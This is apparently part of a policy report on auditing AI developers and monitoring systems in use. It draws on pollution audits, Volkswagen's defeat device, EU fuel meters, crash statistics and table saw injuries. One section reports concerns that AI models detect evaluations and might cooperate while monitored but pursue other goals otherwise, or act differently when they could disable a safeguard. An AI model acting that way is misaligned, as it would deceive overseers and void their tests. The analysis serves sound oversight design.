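In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on assessing their safety practices. NPR reports that developers currently decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five working days to test the Astra model before its release, but it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 working days are often necessary.

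An evaluator with too little time can't do all the work, much like the auditors in Gujarat who were paid low fees. But SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed how little time it had, whereas auditors in Gujarat made up readings. Standards for AI audits should require this kind of disclosure, so that readers can tell a thorough evaluation from a hurried one.

In September, Anthropic offered much more access, announcing that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to business customers, and the companies did not mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases. It is unclear whether the Illinois law would allow such an auditor, because its definitions do not cover what counts as a financial interest.

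METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, takes no payment from AI companies except free use of their models, but it acknowledges that this use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some METR staff have "close personal relationships" with people at the companies. A central payment fund would not remove these ties. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, and people with the right expertise have often worked with the developers before.

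Unlike the experiment in Gujarat, none of these arrangements clearly stops the audited company from choosing its auditor. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but auditors know that a developer unhappy with a report can hire someone else the next year. Gujarat's old rules also relied on qualifications and penalties but let each plant choose its auditor, and false reports were routine.

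Auditors in Illinois will have more to lose because they must sign reports that journalists and competitors can read. In a market with few auditors, each one's reputation also matters more. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation helps, but argue that recent American experience shows it is not enough without oversight.

There are too few large AI developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them, but a regulator could still copy its repeat readings by having a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests. This would be easier in one way than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested, while a plant's emissions could change between visits. Repeating an assessment of internal controls would be harder, because staff who have answered one auditor's questions know what the next will ask.

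### Confidentiality and pooled findings

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A report that explains how an outsider could steal a model would help thieves, and a detailed account of a safeguard may help people get around it. Competitors could learn about a developer's methods. Staff may also be less frank with an auditor if they expect their words to be published. The Illinois law lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must give the reason where they can do so safely.

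These arguments justify withholding parts of a report, but a committee only needs to know how many auditors checked each clause, how many found a deviation, and why. It does not need to know which developer failed or how to attack its systems. If 12 of 30 audits find a deviation from the same clause, and in ten of those 12 the developer and the auditor disagreed about what the clause meant, the committee should rewrite it.

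Gujarat is again a precedent. After the first year, the regulator there received a summary of the auditors' accuracy, without the details needed to penalise any particular plant.

From 2029, a state agency in Illinois must report to the legislature and governor each year. The report must include pooled, anonymous information about serious incidents and anything else the agency considers relevant to the safety of these models. Pooled audit findings would fit in the second category, and the agency could send a copy of the report to standards committees. However, developers may redact the audit reports before the agency sees them, and they might remove the passages a committee needs most. It would be better for the auditors, who have read the full documents, to fill in a short form on each clause and for the agency to add up the results.

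Pooling protects developers less when there are few of them. If a summary says that one of six developers had no working plan for an emergency shutdown, people in the industry may guess which one. The agency could pool several years of audits, but the results would arrive later and describe older systems. It could also publish counts for each clause first and withhold the causes until it has enough audits to keep the companies anonymous. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 could publish causes sooner, since any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply for that certificate.

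## Sampling products and AI systems in use

Before a new car model goes on sale in Europe, a laboratory drives one car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and the authority approves the whole model based on the result. The car is nearly new, and the manufacturer knows the sequence in advance. Millions of people may then drive the same model uphill, in winter or with a roof box. To learn whether the approval test predicts exhaust emissions in everyday driving, standards writers need measurements from cars on the road.

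Which units to examine depends on the question. In a random sample, units are picked by chance, so the share that are faulty is an estimate of the share among all units. If an inspector tests the smoke alarms in 300 flats picked at random across a city and finds 30 dead, about 10% of the city's alarms are probably dead. In a targeted sample, the inspector picks flats where she suspects trouble. She might find 150 dead alarms and learn far more about why alarms fail, but she wouldn't know how common dead alarms are in the city.

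### Three diesel cars in California

One of the most consequential measurements of cars in use tested a targeted sample of three cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, asked West Virginia University to test European diesel cars sold in the United States. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the ICCT specified which kinds of exhaust treatment the cars should have and paid about $69,000 for the work.

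Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments that analyse exhaust during driving. They scanned the cars for engine faults, found none, and drove them over five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They focused on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit, depending on the route, and car B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Car C stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

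Cars A and B also passed the official laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. Car A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and car B 0.016, well below the limit of about 0.043.

Three cars are too few to support conclusions about diesels in general, and Thompson and colleagues confine theirs to the cars they tested. But cars A and B were each tested both in the laboratory and on the road, and a broken catalyst would have raised emissions in both. The official test also starts with a cold engine, which normally produces more nitrogen oxides than the warm engine used at the start of the road tests, so this difference should have made the road results lower.

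Filter cleaning and driving conditions explained only part of the excess. Car A emitted 19% to 90% more while it burned soot out of its particle filter, far too little to explain a fifteenfold excess. Driving conditions mattered more for car B. It averaged six times the limit on a journey of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington state, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

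### Volkswagen's software and the European road test

The exhaust measurements could not show what caused the discrepancy. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that cars A and B were Volkswagens. California's regulator investigated the discrepancy, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

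Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, says that serendipity played a major role. A routine programme of road tests would have depended less on luck. It would still have needed a regulator like California's, with the authority to question the manufacturer, because outside researchers who measure a discrepancy can't make a company explain it.

The discovery also showed standards writers that they needed to repair the test, which was so predictable that software could recognise it. At least one manufacturer could come close to meeting the limit itself, since Car C mostly met it on the road. Making the limit stricter would have done little about cars that met it only in the laboratory.

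The EU has required on-road tests for new models since 2017, but it began preparing them before the scandal. ICCT (2014), published in October, analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, totalling more than 140 hours of driving. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was already writing on-road tests into the approval rules.

Testing a car on the road makes it harder for the car's software to recognise the test, but it doesn't replace sampling cars in use. ICCT (2020) lists questions that more data from such cars could answer, including how often owners tamper with their exhaust systems and whether any defeat devices remain undiscovered. Researchers would need a random sample to find out how common tampering is, but they would do better to concentrate on models with suspicious readings when looking for another defeat device.

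### Fuel meters in new European cars

Portable instruments are expensive, so studies that use them cover few cars. The EU avoids this limit for fuel consumption by requiring new cars registered since 2021 to carry a meter that records how much fuel they burn and how far they travel. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or during servicing, and since May 2023 national authorities have also had to collect them at roadworthiness inspections. Carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated from the fuel burned, so the readings can be compared with the official test result.

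The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631 on the evolution* (2024) gives the first findings, which cover 617,194 cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide than their official figure and diesel cars 18.1% more. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery chargeable from the mains, emitted 139 grams per kilometre, about 3.5 times their official figure of 40.

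For ordinary petrol and diesel cars, the average gap under the newer test was 21.2%, roughly half the gap of around 40% seen by 2017 under the previous laboratory test. The Commission had assumed a gap of about 16% when it planned its emission limits, and it calls the measured gap compatible with that, which is a generous reading of the average. Weighting each car by the distance it travelled, however, lowers the gap to 18.1%, and this figure is the better guide to total emissions. The unweighted average better reflects what the owner of a typical car can expect.

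The sample was large but not random. It covered only 7.2% of the new cars, and two manufacturers, Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz, supplied 43% of it, largely because few companies made much use of over-the-air transmission. The sampled petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than the average new one, and heavy cars tend to have larger gaps, so the figures for petrol and diesel cars may be somewhat too high.

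This bias can't explain the result for plug-in hybrids. Among manufacturers with more than 500 petrol hybrids in the data, average emissions were 170% to 345% above the official figures.

The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency includes 9.9 million cars and vans from 58 manufacturers, about sixteen times as many vehicles as the first.

### The formula for plug-in hybrids

The laboratory measures a plug-in hybrid in two states, once while it draws down its battery and once after the battery has run low. The official figure is a weighted average of the two:

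official consumption = U × C₁ + (1 − U) × C₂.

C₁ is consumption while the battery runs down, C₂ is consumption afterwards, and U, the utility factor, is the share of driving that regulators expect in the first state. Suppose a car uses 1 litre per 100 km in the first state and 7 in the second. Its official consumption is 2.2 litres with a utility factor of 0.8, and 4.6 with a factor of 0.4. The official figure could therefore be misleading even if the laboratory measured both states perfectly, because regulators might misjudge how much driving people do in each.

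The utility factor rises with the car's battery range, along a curve that regulators can adjust through a single number, a distance they call dₙ. A larger dₙ means that the same battery range earns a lower utility factor. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, used meter data from about a million hybrids to calculate how far consumption on the road would exceed the official figure under different values:

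| Version of the formula | dₙ | Average excess over official consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | Over 300% |
| 2025–2026 | 2,200 km | About 100% |
| Planned from 2027 | 4,260 km | About 40% |
| Needed to match ordinary cars | About 7,200 km | About 20% |

The Commission adopted the two planned changes in 2023, before it published its first meter report, so the meters did not prompt the correction. They showed that the correction was in the right direction but too small. The figures for the newer formulas are predictions, though, because Plötz and colleagues applied those formulas to cars designed under the old one.

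The Commission attributed the gap mainly to drivers charging their cars less often than the formula assumed. Plötz and colleagues found another cause in the meter data, which separately record how far a car travels in each state and how much of that distance it covers with the engine off. Even while the battery was running down, the engine started often enough to burn 2.8 litres per 100 km on average. Persuading people to charge more often would therefore close only part of the gap.

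The gap has widened since then. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport, and its *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that hybrids registered in 2024 emit 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official 24. Emissions on the road have barely changed since the 2021 cars, while the official figure has dropped from 40 to 24. The 2024 cars predate the first correction, so their emissions can't show whether it works.

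The Commission has proposed postponing the second correction from November 2026 to January 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. The Commission says manufacturers need time to invest in better hybrids, and the German car industry's association welcomed the delay. But in the draft, the Commission also acknowledges a "significant difference" between official and on-road emissions. Under the proposal, regulators would regularly update the formula from meter data starting in 2030. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

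A requirement can therefore create its own field data, in this case on a scale that no research project could match. Regulators, academics and campaigners now base their arguments on the same data, but nobody is obliged to revise the formula because of it. A meter also records only what its designers chose to measure. These meters measure fuel and electricity, so they would not have caught Volkswagen's excess nitrogen oxides.

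### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring AI

No comparable meter exists for AI systems, and the people who monitor them do not agree on what it should record. NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, then called CAISI, held three workshops on the subject in April and May 2025. Participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and companies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST numbers AI 800-4, sorted their remarks, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring:

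| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable answers to compare outputs with |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
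| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on society | Harm spread thinly over many people escapes incident logs |

Some difficulties affect all six. Monitoring costs money and takes skilled staff, and competition pushes companies to release products quickly. A developer often doesn't know how other companies use its model unless those companies monitor that use and report back. The participants also lacked trusted guidelines. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

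Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure any AI system, so their study can't show which difficulty causes the most harm. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which might mean that researchers neglect the subject or that the workshops attracted people who care about it. The study is more useful as a list of questions that the writers of a monitoring standard would have to settle. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the open questions.

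### Sampling conversations and agent logs

The use of an AI system is easier to record than to assess. A developer can store each conversation, and a log can list every file an agent opened and every command it ran. A fuel meter produces a number, but somebody has to read a conversation and decide whether the answer was faulty. With millions of conversations a day, people can read only a sample.

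Suppose reviewers draw 1,000 conversations at random and find 10 with a fault. The estimated rate p is 1%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points either way. A more exact method, which allows for the small number of faults, gives a range from 0.5% to 1.8%. Among a million conversations, that means anywhere from about 5,000 to 18,000 faulty ones. To halve the margin, the reviewers would have to read four times as many. If they found no faults at all, the formula would give a margin of zero, which is obviously wrong, and they would need a different method.

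Reviewers' mistakes matter more when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 sampled conversations are faulty, reviewers who catch nine of them but wrongly object to 1% of the sound ones will report about 19 faults. A developer can measure these mistakes by having two people read the same conversations independently and a third settle their disagreements.

A standard also has to define what it counts. If 1% of conversations contain a fault and faults occur at random, about 40% of people who have 50 conversations will encounter at least one. For agents the choice is harder, because one session may contain three actions and another 3,000. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in 3,000 actions has a low fault rate per action, but the user who lost the file will count the whole session as a failure. As with the fuel meters, it makes sense to publish both rates, per action and per session.

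Sampling from logs also avoids a weakness of user feedback. One participant in NIST's workshops pointed out that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Their answers can help a developer find faults worth studying, but can't be used to work out how often those faults occur.

### What an automatic filter misses

Reading a random sample of 1,000 conversations to find 10 faulty ones is slow, so a developer may first use a program, often another AI model, to flag suspicious conversations. The program might flag 20,000 out of a million. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and found 300 faulty, that would be 30 times as many as in the random sample, and would suggest that about 6,000 of the flagged conversations are faulty.

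That figure omits every fault in the other 980,000. To estimate those, the reviewers must read a random sample of the conversations that the filter did not flag. If a sample of 1,000 contains five faults, the filter has missed about 4,900 in all, though the true number could plausibly be from 1,600 to 11,400. The total would then be about 10,900 faults, and the filter would have caught little more than half of them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also did not estimate how many faults its filter missed.

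Trends are also misleading without this second sample. If the developer improves the filter so that it catches 8,000 of the faults instead of 6,000, the count rises by a third although the AI system hasn't changed. A standard that requires developers to report the number of flagged faults would therefore penalise them for improving their filters. A better standard would require an estimated fault rate, the size of both samples, and the share of faults that the filter misses.

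### Comparing a test result with the rate in use

The fuel meters are useful largely because they measure the same quantity as the laboratory test. Developers can similarly predict before release how often a fault will occur, then check the prediction against a sample from use. Rao and colleagues cite research recommending such comparisons, which would help developers improve the tests. They also note that even extensive testing does not always predict how a model will perform.

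The comparison is meaningful only if the definition of a fault, the reviewers' instructions and the model version stay the same. The sample must also be large enough. If a developer predicted a fault rate of 0.5%, 10 faults in 1,000 conversations would be just about consistent with the prediction, but 40 in 4,000, the same rate, would contradict it.

A test may fail to predict how a system performs in use because it measured the system badly or because users do things that the test's writers did not expect. An AI developer can find out which by running the model in the test setting on requests sampled from use. If faults are as common as they were in use, the original test contained the wrong questions. If they are much less common, something about the test setting changes how the model behaves.

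### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor it after sale. The provider must have a plan and must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources. The monitoring should be in proportion to the technology and its risks. There is little experience of this duty so far, because the requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

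Involving deployers is sensible, because they often see outcomes that the provider can't. The provider of a recruitment tool knows which applicants the tool ranked highly, but only the employer learns how the people it hired turned out. Neither learns much about the applicants who were rejected.

Article 72 leaves far more to the company than the fuel-meter rules do. The EU prescribed what a fuel meter records, required manufacturers to send in the readings, and publishes the results for each manufacturer. Article 72 doesn't set a common measure, sample size or sampling method, so two providers could both comply and produce figures that nobody can compare. Apart from reports of serious incidents, the findings mostly stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them. Nannini and colleagues found no route for these findings to reach JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards.

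JTC 21 could make the duty more useful without a change in the law. For each kind of system, a harmonised standard could name a few faults to count, define them in the same words used for the test before sale, and set a minimum random sample. Companies would not have to follow the standard, but many probably would, because they would then be presumed to comply with the law.

### Software and models that recognise tests

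Rao and colleagues report that some AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. They also quote researchers who worry that a model might cooperate while it detects monitoring and pursue other goals when it does not. As in the case of Volkswagen's software, the test differs from ordinary use in recognisable ways, so a good result may hold only under test conditions.

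Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, and a law could forbid it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer would have nothing to remove under a ban on defeat devices. A model might also detect that a task looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway, so evaluators have to show a difference in behaviour before they discount a test result.

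Problems in an AI model could take more sampling to find than Volkswagen's software did. Volkswagen's software affected so much ordinary driving that two cars were enough to expose it. A model might behave differently only in unusual situations, such as when it has a chance to disable a safeguard. These may hardly ever arise in ordinary use, so a sample of 1,000 conversations could easily contain none.

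Portable instruments measured a car's exhaust emissions whether or not its software detected a test. Logs of ordinary use are the closest equivalent for AI, because most users are not testing anything. But a model might also infer that someone reads the logs, or misclassify a real request as a test. The most convincing feature of the diesel study was that it compared the same car in a test and on the road. Rerunning sampled requests in a test setting, as described above, would allow the same comparison. It would work best for faults common enough to appear in the sample.

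### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and employees paste in company documents. Removing names from the logs does not always protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user. Laws on personal data may also prevent a developer from sharing logs without consent.

Some developers publish summaries instead. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, reports patterns across many conversations. More detailed summaries carry a greater risk of exposing someone, and Clio's creators acknowledge that it can't establish for certain what a user intended. These limits matter less to a standards committee than they would to an investigator, because the committee needs only the number of conversations sampled, the number of faults of each kind, and perhaps a few invented examples.

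Refusals can distort the sample, however. Car owners may refuse to share their fuel-meter readings with the manufacturer, though probably few have a strong reason to refuse. With AI, the refusals may come from hospitals, banks and law firms, whose contracts with the developer can block the sharing of logs. A fault rate that excludes them would describe casual use and omit some of the places where faults do the most harm. Developers should publish which kinds of customer the sample leaves out. Large customers could also draw and review their own samples, and pass on only the counts.

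Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold results. EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* contains results from engine makers' tests of their own engines in use, with confidential business information removed. An AI developer could likewise publish a fault rate without revealing how it trained the model. The developer has a better case for keeping the details of its filters private, since people who want to misuse the system could use those details to evade the filters.

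If a developer keeps its logs private, someone else should choose the sample. An outsider can select the conversations at random without reading them, and the developer's own staff can do most of the reviewing. An independent reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could then recheck a random fifth of the staff's verdicts, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the pollution readings.

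## Accident and injury statistics

Exhaust readings and sampled conversations show how a product behaves in use. But most safety requirements exist to prevent deaths and injuries, so their writers also need to know how many people are killed or hurt.

Researchers need more than a complete count of fire deaths to tell whether a city's smoke alarm rule works. They also need the exposure (here, the number of homes), a comparison group of similar homes without alarms, and a record of which burnt homes had a working alarm. Few standards writers have all of this information.

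### The American census of fatal crashes

NHTSA, the US car safety agency, has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975, and researchers can usually work out from a car's model and year which safety equipment it had. The agency also began evaluating its own standards in 1975, six years before an executive order required federal agencies to do so. By June 2014 it had published 82 evaluations. According to Kahane, they found a clear benefit of some kind for 37 of 44 technologies, so NHTSA did not endorse everything it had required.

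Comparing death rates over time would give the standards too much credit. In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks, or 4.3 per 100 million miles. By 2012 the rate was 0.8, a fall of 81%. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology reduced the risk by 56% and everything else, such as safer roads, better medicine and a smaller share of young drivers, reduced it by 57%. (The two combine by multiplication: 0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19.)

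To isolate one technology, NHTSA usually compares cars built just before and just after a model received it. For air bags it could also compare two people in the same car, because many models had an air bag for the driver several years before they had one for the front passenger. The agency took crashes in which both seats were occupied and at least one of the two people died:

| Air bags in the car | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
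|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,535 | 24,168 | 0.932 |
| Driver only | 3,654 | 4,420 | 0.827 |

The air bag therefore reduced drivers' risk of death by

1 − 0.827 / 0.932 ≈ 11%.

This calculation doesn't require mileage data, because the passenger was in the same crash as the driver. A second method, which compared frontal crashes with other kinds, gave 13%, and NHTSA settled on 12%.

### How Kahane estimated the lives saved

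Kahane converted these percentages into numbers of people. If seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45%, then 100 deaths among people wearing belts imply

100 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 182

potential deaths, so the belts saved about 82 people who do not appear in the census.

Kahane's model removes a car's safety technologies one at a time, starting with the newest. In Kahane's example, 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars from 1999. Without air bags, 510 would have died. Without air bags or belts, 879 would have died, and if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, the number would have been 1,000. The three technologies together saved 619 drivers. Removing them in a different order would give the same total but could divide it differently among the three.

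Kahane applied this method to the whole census, extended the analysis to the years before 1975, and estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of these, energy-absorbing steering columns for 79,989, and frontal air bags for 42,856.

Nobody can identify the people who were saved, and Kahane calls the assumption that they exist a "leap of faith". The model also requires accurate records of whether the people who died were wearing seat belts. NHTSA has checked these records against roadside surveys and considers them accurate.

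The assumption that everything else would have stayed the same is harder to accept. In the model, deaths without the technologies exceed 61,000 in 2005, almost twice the actual number. Kahane acknowledges that the public might then have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing. The total is a reasonable measure of how much protection the equipment gave, but a poor estimate of how many people would have died in a country without it.

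### Separating a technology from its rule

The 613,501 lives saved also include some that the standards did not save, because Kahane counts equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. A committee that wants to know whether its rule mattered has to ask what manufacturers would have done without it.

The standard for windscreens shows how much the effect of a requirement can differ from the effect of a design change. Since January 1970 it has required a windscreen to stay mostly attached in a 30 mph crash test, so that people do not fly out through the opening. General Motors had already begun gluing windscreens to the frame in 1963. Other American manufacturers used rubber gaskets, which passed the test, on some models until the mid-1970s.

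In real crashes of similar severity, windscreen gaskets in American cars came loose along 22% of their length before the standard and 23% after it. Glued windscreens came loose along only about 15%, but they held equally well in cars built before the standard. The standard did make a difference in German cars, where manufacturers added plastic clips to loose gaskets and the figure fell from 59% to 37%. Kahane credits glued windscreens with saving 9,853 lives, but most of those lives were probably saved by the manufacturers' switch to glue rather than by the standard.

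Cars had seat belts for years, but the belts did not achieve much until states began to require people to wear them. Mainly because of these laws, the number of lives saved each year by all vehicle safety technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988.

NHTSA tried to overcome people's reluctance to buckle up by requiring automatic protection, phased in from September 1986. Manufacturers could comply with air bags or with belts that wrapped around the occupant automatically. At first, over 90% of the cars that complied had automatic belts. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, checked 253 parked cars with the most common kind of three-point automatic belt and found that people had unbuckled more than 99% of the belts, which turned them into ordinary ones. Another design, in which only the shoulder strap was automatic, reduced deaths by 32%, compared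 with 45% for an ordinary three-point belt, partly because many people did not fasten the separate lap belt. Manufacturers sold 31 million cars with automatic belts before air bags replaced the belts.

### How field data corrected the air bag test

NHTSA's early forecasts for air bags were far too high. In 1977 it predicted that they would reduce deaths among unbelted people by 40%, largely because they protected dummies in crash tests at 35 mph. It assumed that they would prevent nearly every death in frontal crashes up to that speed. Before the 1984 rule, two analysts separately read about 800 records of real deaths and concluded that air bags would probably not have helped in 72% to 77% of them, for example because the person had been thrown from the car or had hit its side. NHTSA halved its forecast to 20%, which was much closer to the 12% it later measured.

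The test also made air bags more dangerous to some people. In the early 1980s fewer than one American in five wore a seat belt, so NHTSA required air bags to protect an unbelted adult-size dummy when a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph. The bag had to inflate within about 50 milliseconds, and many burst out at 200 mph or more. That was safe for an adult sitting well back, but a baby in a rear-facing seat was right next to the bag, an unbelted child could slide towards it when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat close to the wheel.

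By late 1995 NHTSA had identified 30 people whom air bags had killed in crashes they should have survived. Passenger air bags had become common in new cars only a year or two earlier. They reduced deaths among adult passengers by 14%, so the danger was not visible in the average effect. When researchers analysed children separately, they found that children aged 12 or under had a 22% higher risk of death with passenger air bags than without them. For babies in rear-facing seats, the risk in head-on crashes was about five and a half times as high.

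In March 1997, about 17 months after it started work on the problem, NHTSA let manufacturers replace the barrier crash test with a sled test in which the vehicle slows more gradually. Manufacturers then designed air bags that used less gas or released it more slowly, and almost all new cars had these by model year 1999.

NHTSA then checked whether the change had reduced protection for adults. The ratio of drivers' deaths in frontal crashes to those in other crashes was practically the same, at 1.293 with the old bags and 1.291 with the new. Among children, confirmed deaths caused by air bags were 83% lower with the new bags, at 62 per billion years of vehicle registration compared with about 350 with the old. Both rates cover 1998 to 2003, so the campaign to move children to the back seat can't explain most of the gap, though families with newer cars may have been more careful.

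A second change, phased in from 2003 to 2006, required air bags that stay off or inflate gently when a child is in the seat. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed 171 deaths of children from the original bags, 20 from the redesigned ones and none from the newest. But it learned of such cases only when somebody reported them, and Kahane warns that reporting may have become less complete as public attention faded. As a check, the census of fatal crashes shows that children in front seats were about as likely to die in frontal crashes with the newest bags as with the redesigned ones, and far less likely than with the original ones.

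As a temporary remedy, NHTSA also allowed manufacturers to fit pickup trucks with a switch to turn off the passenger's air bag from 1995, because these trucks often have no back seat for a child. In a survey of 3,182 trucks in 2000, the switch was off for 86% of babies but only 30% of children aged 11 or 12. It was also off for 56% of passengers aged 70 or over, whom the air bag would have helped. Kahane estimates that 114 adults died by 2012 because someone had turned the air bag off, although air bags in trucks with the switch saved 453 others.

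### The guard requirement for table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. UL, the American safety organisation, writes a voluntary standard for these saws that has required a new type of guard since January 2010. The guard comes apart so that users can remove only the pieces in the way of a particular cut. A curved plate behind the blade keeps the wood from pinching it.

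The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments. CPSC compared 2004–2009 with 2010–2015 and found no discernible change in the number of blade injuries. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) extended the analysis:

| Year | Estimated injuries | 95% range | Injuries per 10,000 saws in use |
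|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 24,000–36,200 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 25,100–36,500 | 37.2 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 27,800–41,300 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 24,100–35,900 | 29.9 |

Neither the number of injuries nor the rate shows a statistically significant trend. Amputations and hospital admissions did not change significantly either.

The new guard may still have a modest benefit that these figures don't show. Each estimate may be off by about 20% either way, and people keep old saws for many years. If half the saws in use had the new guard and the guard reduced the risk of injury by a fifth, injuries would fall by only 10%.

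A separate CPSC study of injuries in 2017 pointed to a much larger benefit. The study recorded which guard each saw had. According to Product Safety Letter (2019), the Power Tool Institute, which represents manufacturers, cited the study's finding that the risk was 7.19 times higher without the new guard. Consumer groups replied in Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on staff report regarding table saw safety* that the claimed difference "defies common sense".

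The consumer groups have the better argument. If the new guard divided the risk by 7.19 and half the saws in use had one, total injuries would have fallen by about 43%, but the hospital data show no such drop. The 2017 study may have used a wrong estimate of how many saws had each guard. Owners of newer saws may also have used them less, which would not show up in the usual measure of exposure, the number of saws in use. CPSC's staff proposed a survey of saws and their users to find out.

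The guard might also achieve little because people remove it from saws that met the standard when sold, either to see the blade better or to make certain cuts. The Power Tool Institute examined 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws sold with the new guard, and more than half of those users had removed it before the accident.

CPSC therefore proposed requiring saws to detect contact with a person and limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres. It estimated that this would prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, with net benefits of at least $1.28 billion. UL had put similar requirements to a vote in 2015 and 2016 with the support of CPSC's staff. Both votes failed, and better injury data might not have changed the results.

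CPSC withdrew its proposal in September 2025. In the Federal Register (2025), the commission said only that it no longer intends to issue the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* gives general reasons, including cost and competition, neither of which affects how well the existing guard works. The worry about competition had some basis, because people associated with SawStop, a company with patents on this technology, filed the original petition in 2003.

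### Crashes of automated cars

AI standards writers can get some of the data for automated cars that NHTSA has for ordinary cars, because operators of automated cars can record both crashes and miles driven. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order did not require them to report miles driven, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA has since changed which crashes companies must report, so a lower count may reflect a looser rule rather than safer cars.

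Some operators publish their mileage, including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers have reported that its taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The company has an interest in that result, but outsiders can check part of it against the crash reports.

Much of the disagreement is about which human drivers to compare with. A national average includes motorways, where cars crash less often per mile, so it makes a fleet that drives on city streets look worse. It also includes drunk drivers and icy roads, which make the fleet look better. The age of the cars matters too. In 2012 only 20% of cars on American roads had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. Comparing a new automated fleet with all human-driven cars would therefore attribute the benefits of newer equipment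 to the driving software.

Minor crashes are especially hard to compare. If human drivers report half of theirs and an automated fleet reports all of its own, the fleet will look twice as dangerous even when the true rates are equal. It is fairer to compare crashes that set off an air bag or seriously injure someone, though a fleet must drive many more miles to have enough of them.

The right comparison for automated cars depends on the decision being made. A city that wants to replace taxi drivers should compare the fleet with sober professionals in well-maintained cars, while an average driver is a better benchmark for cars that people would buy for themselves. Neither comparison can show whether a particular requirement works. To show that, researchers would have to compare automated cars that meet the requirement with similar ones that do not, much as NHTSA did with windscreens. Only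 a few companies run large fleets, and they update their software often, so it would be hard to attribute a change in crashes to one requirement.

### Why AI incident databases can't give rates

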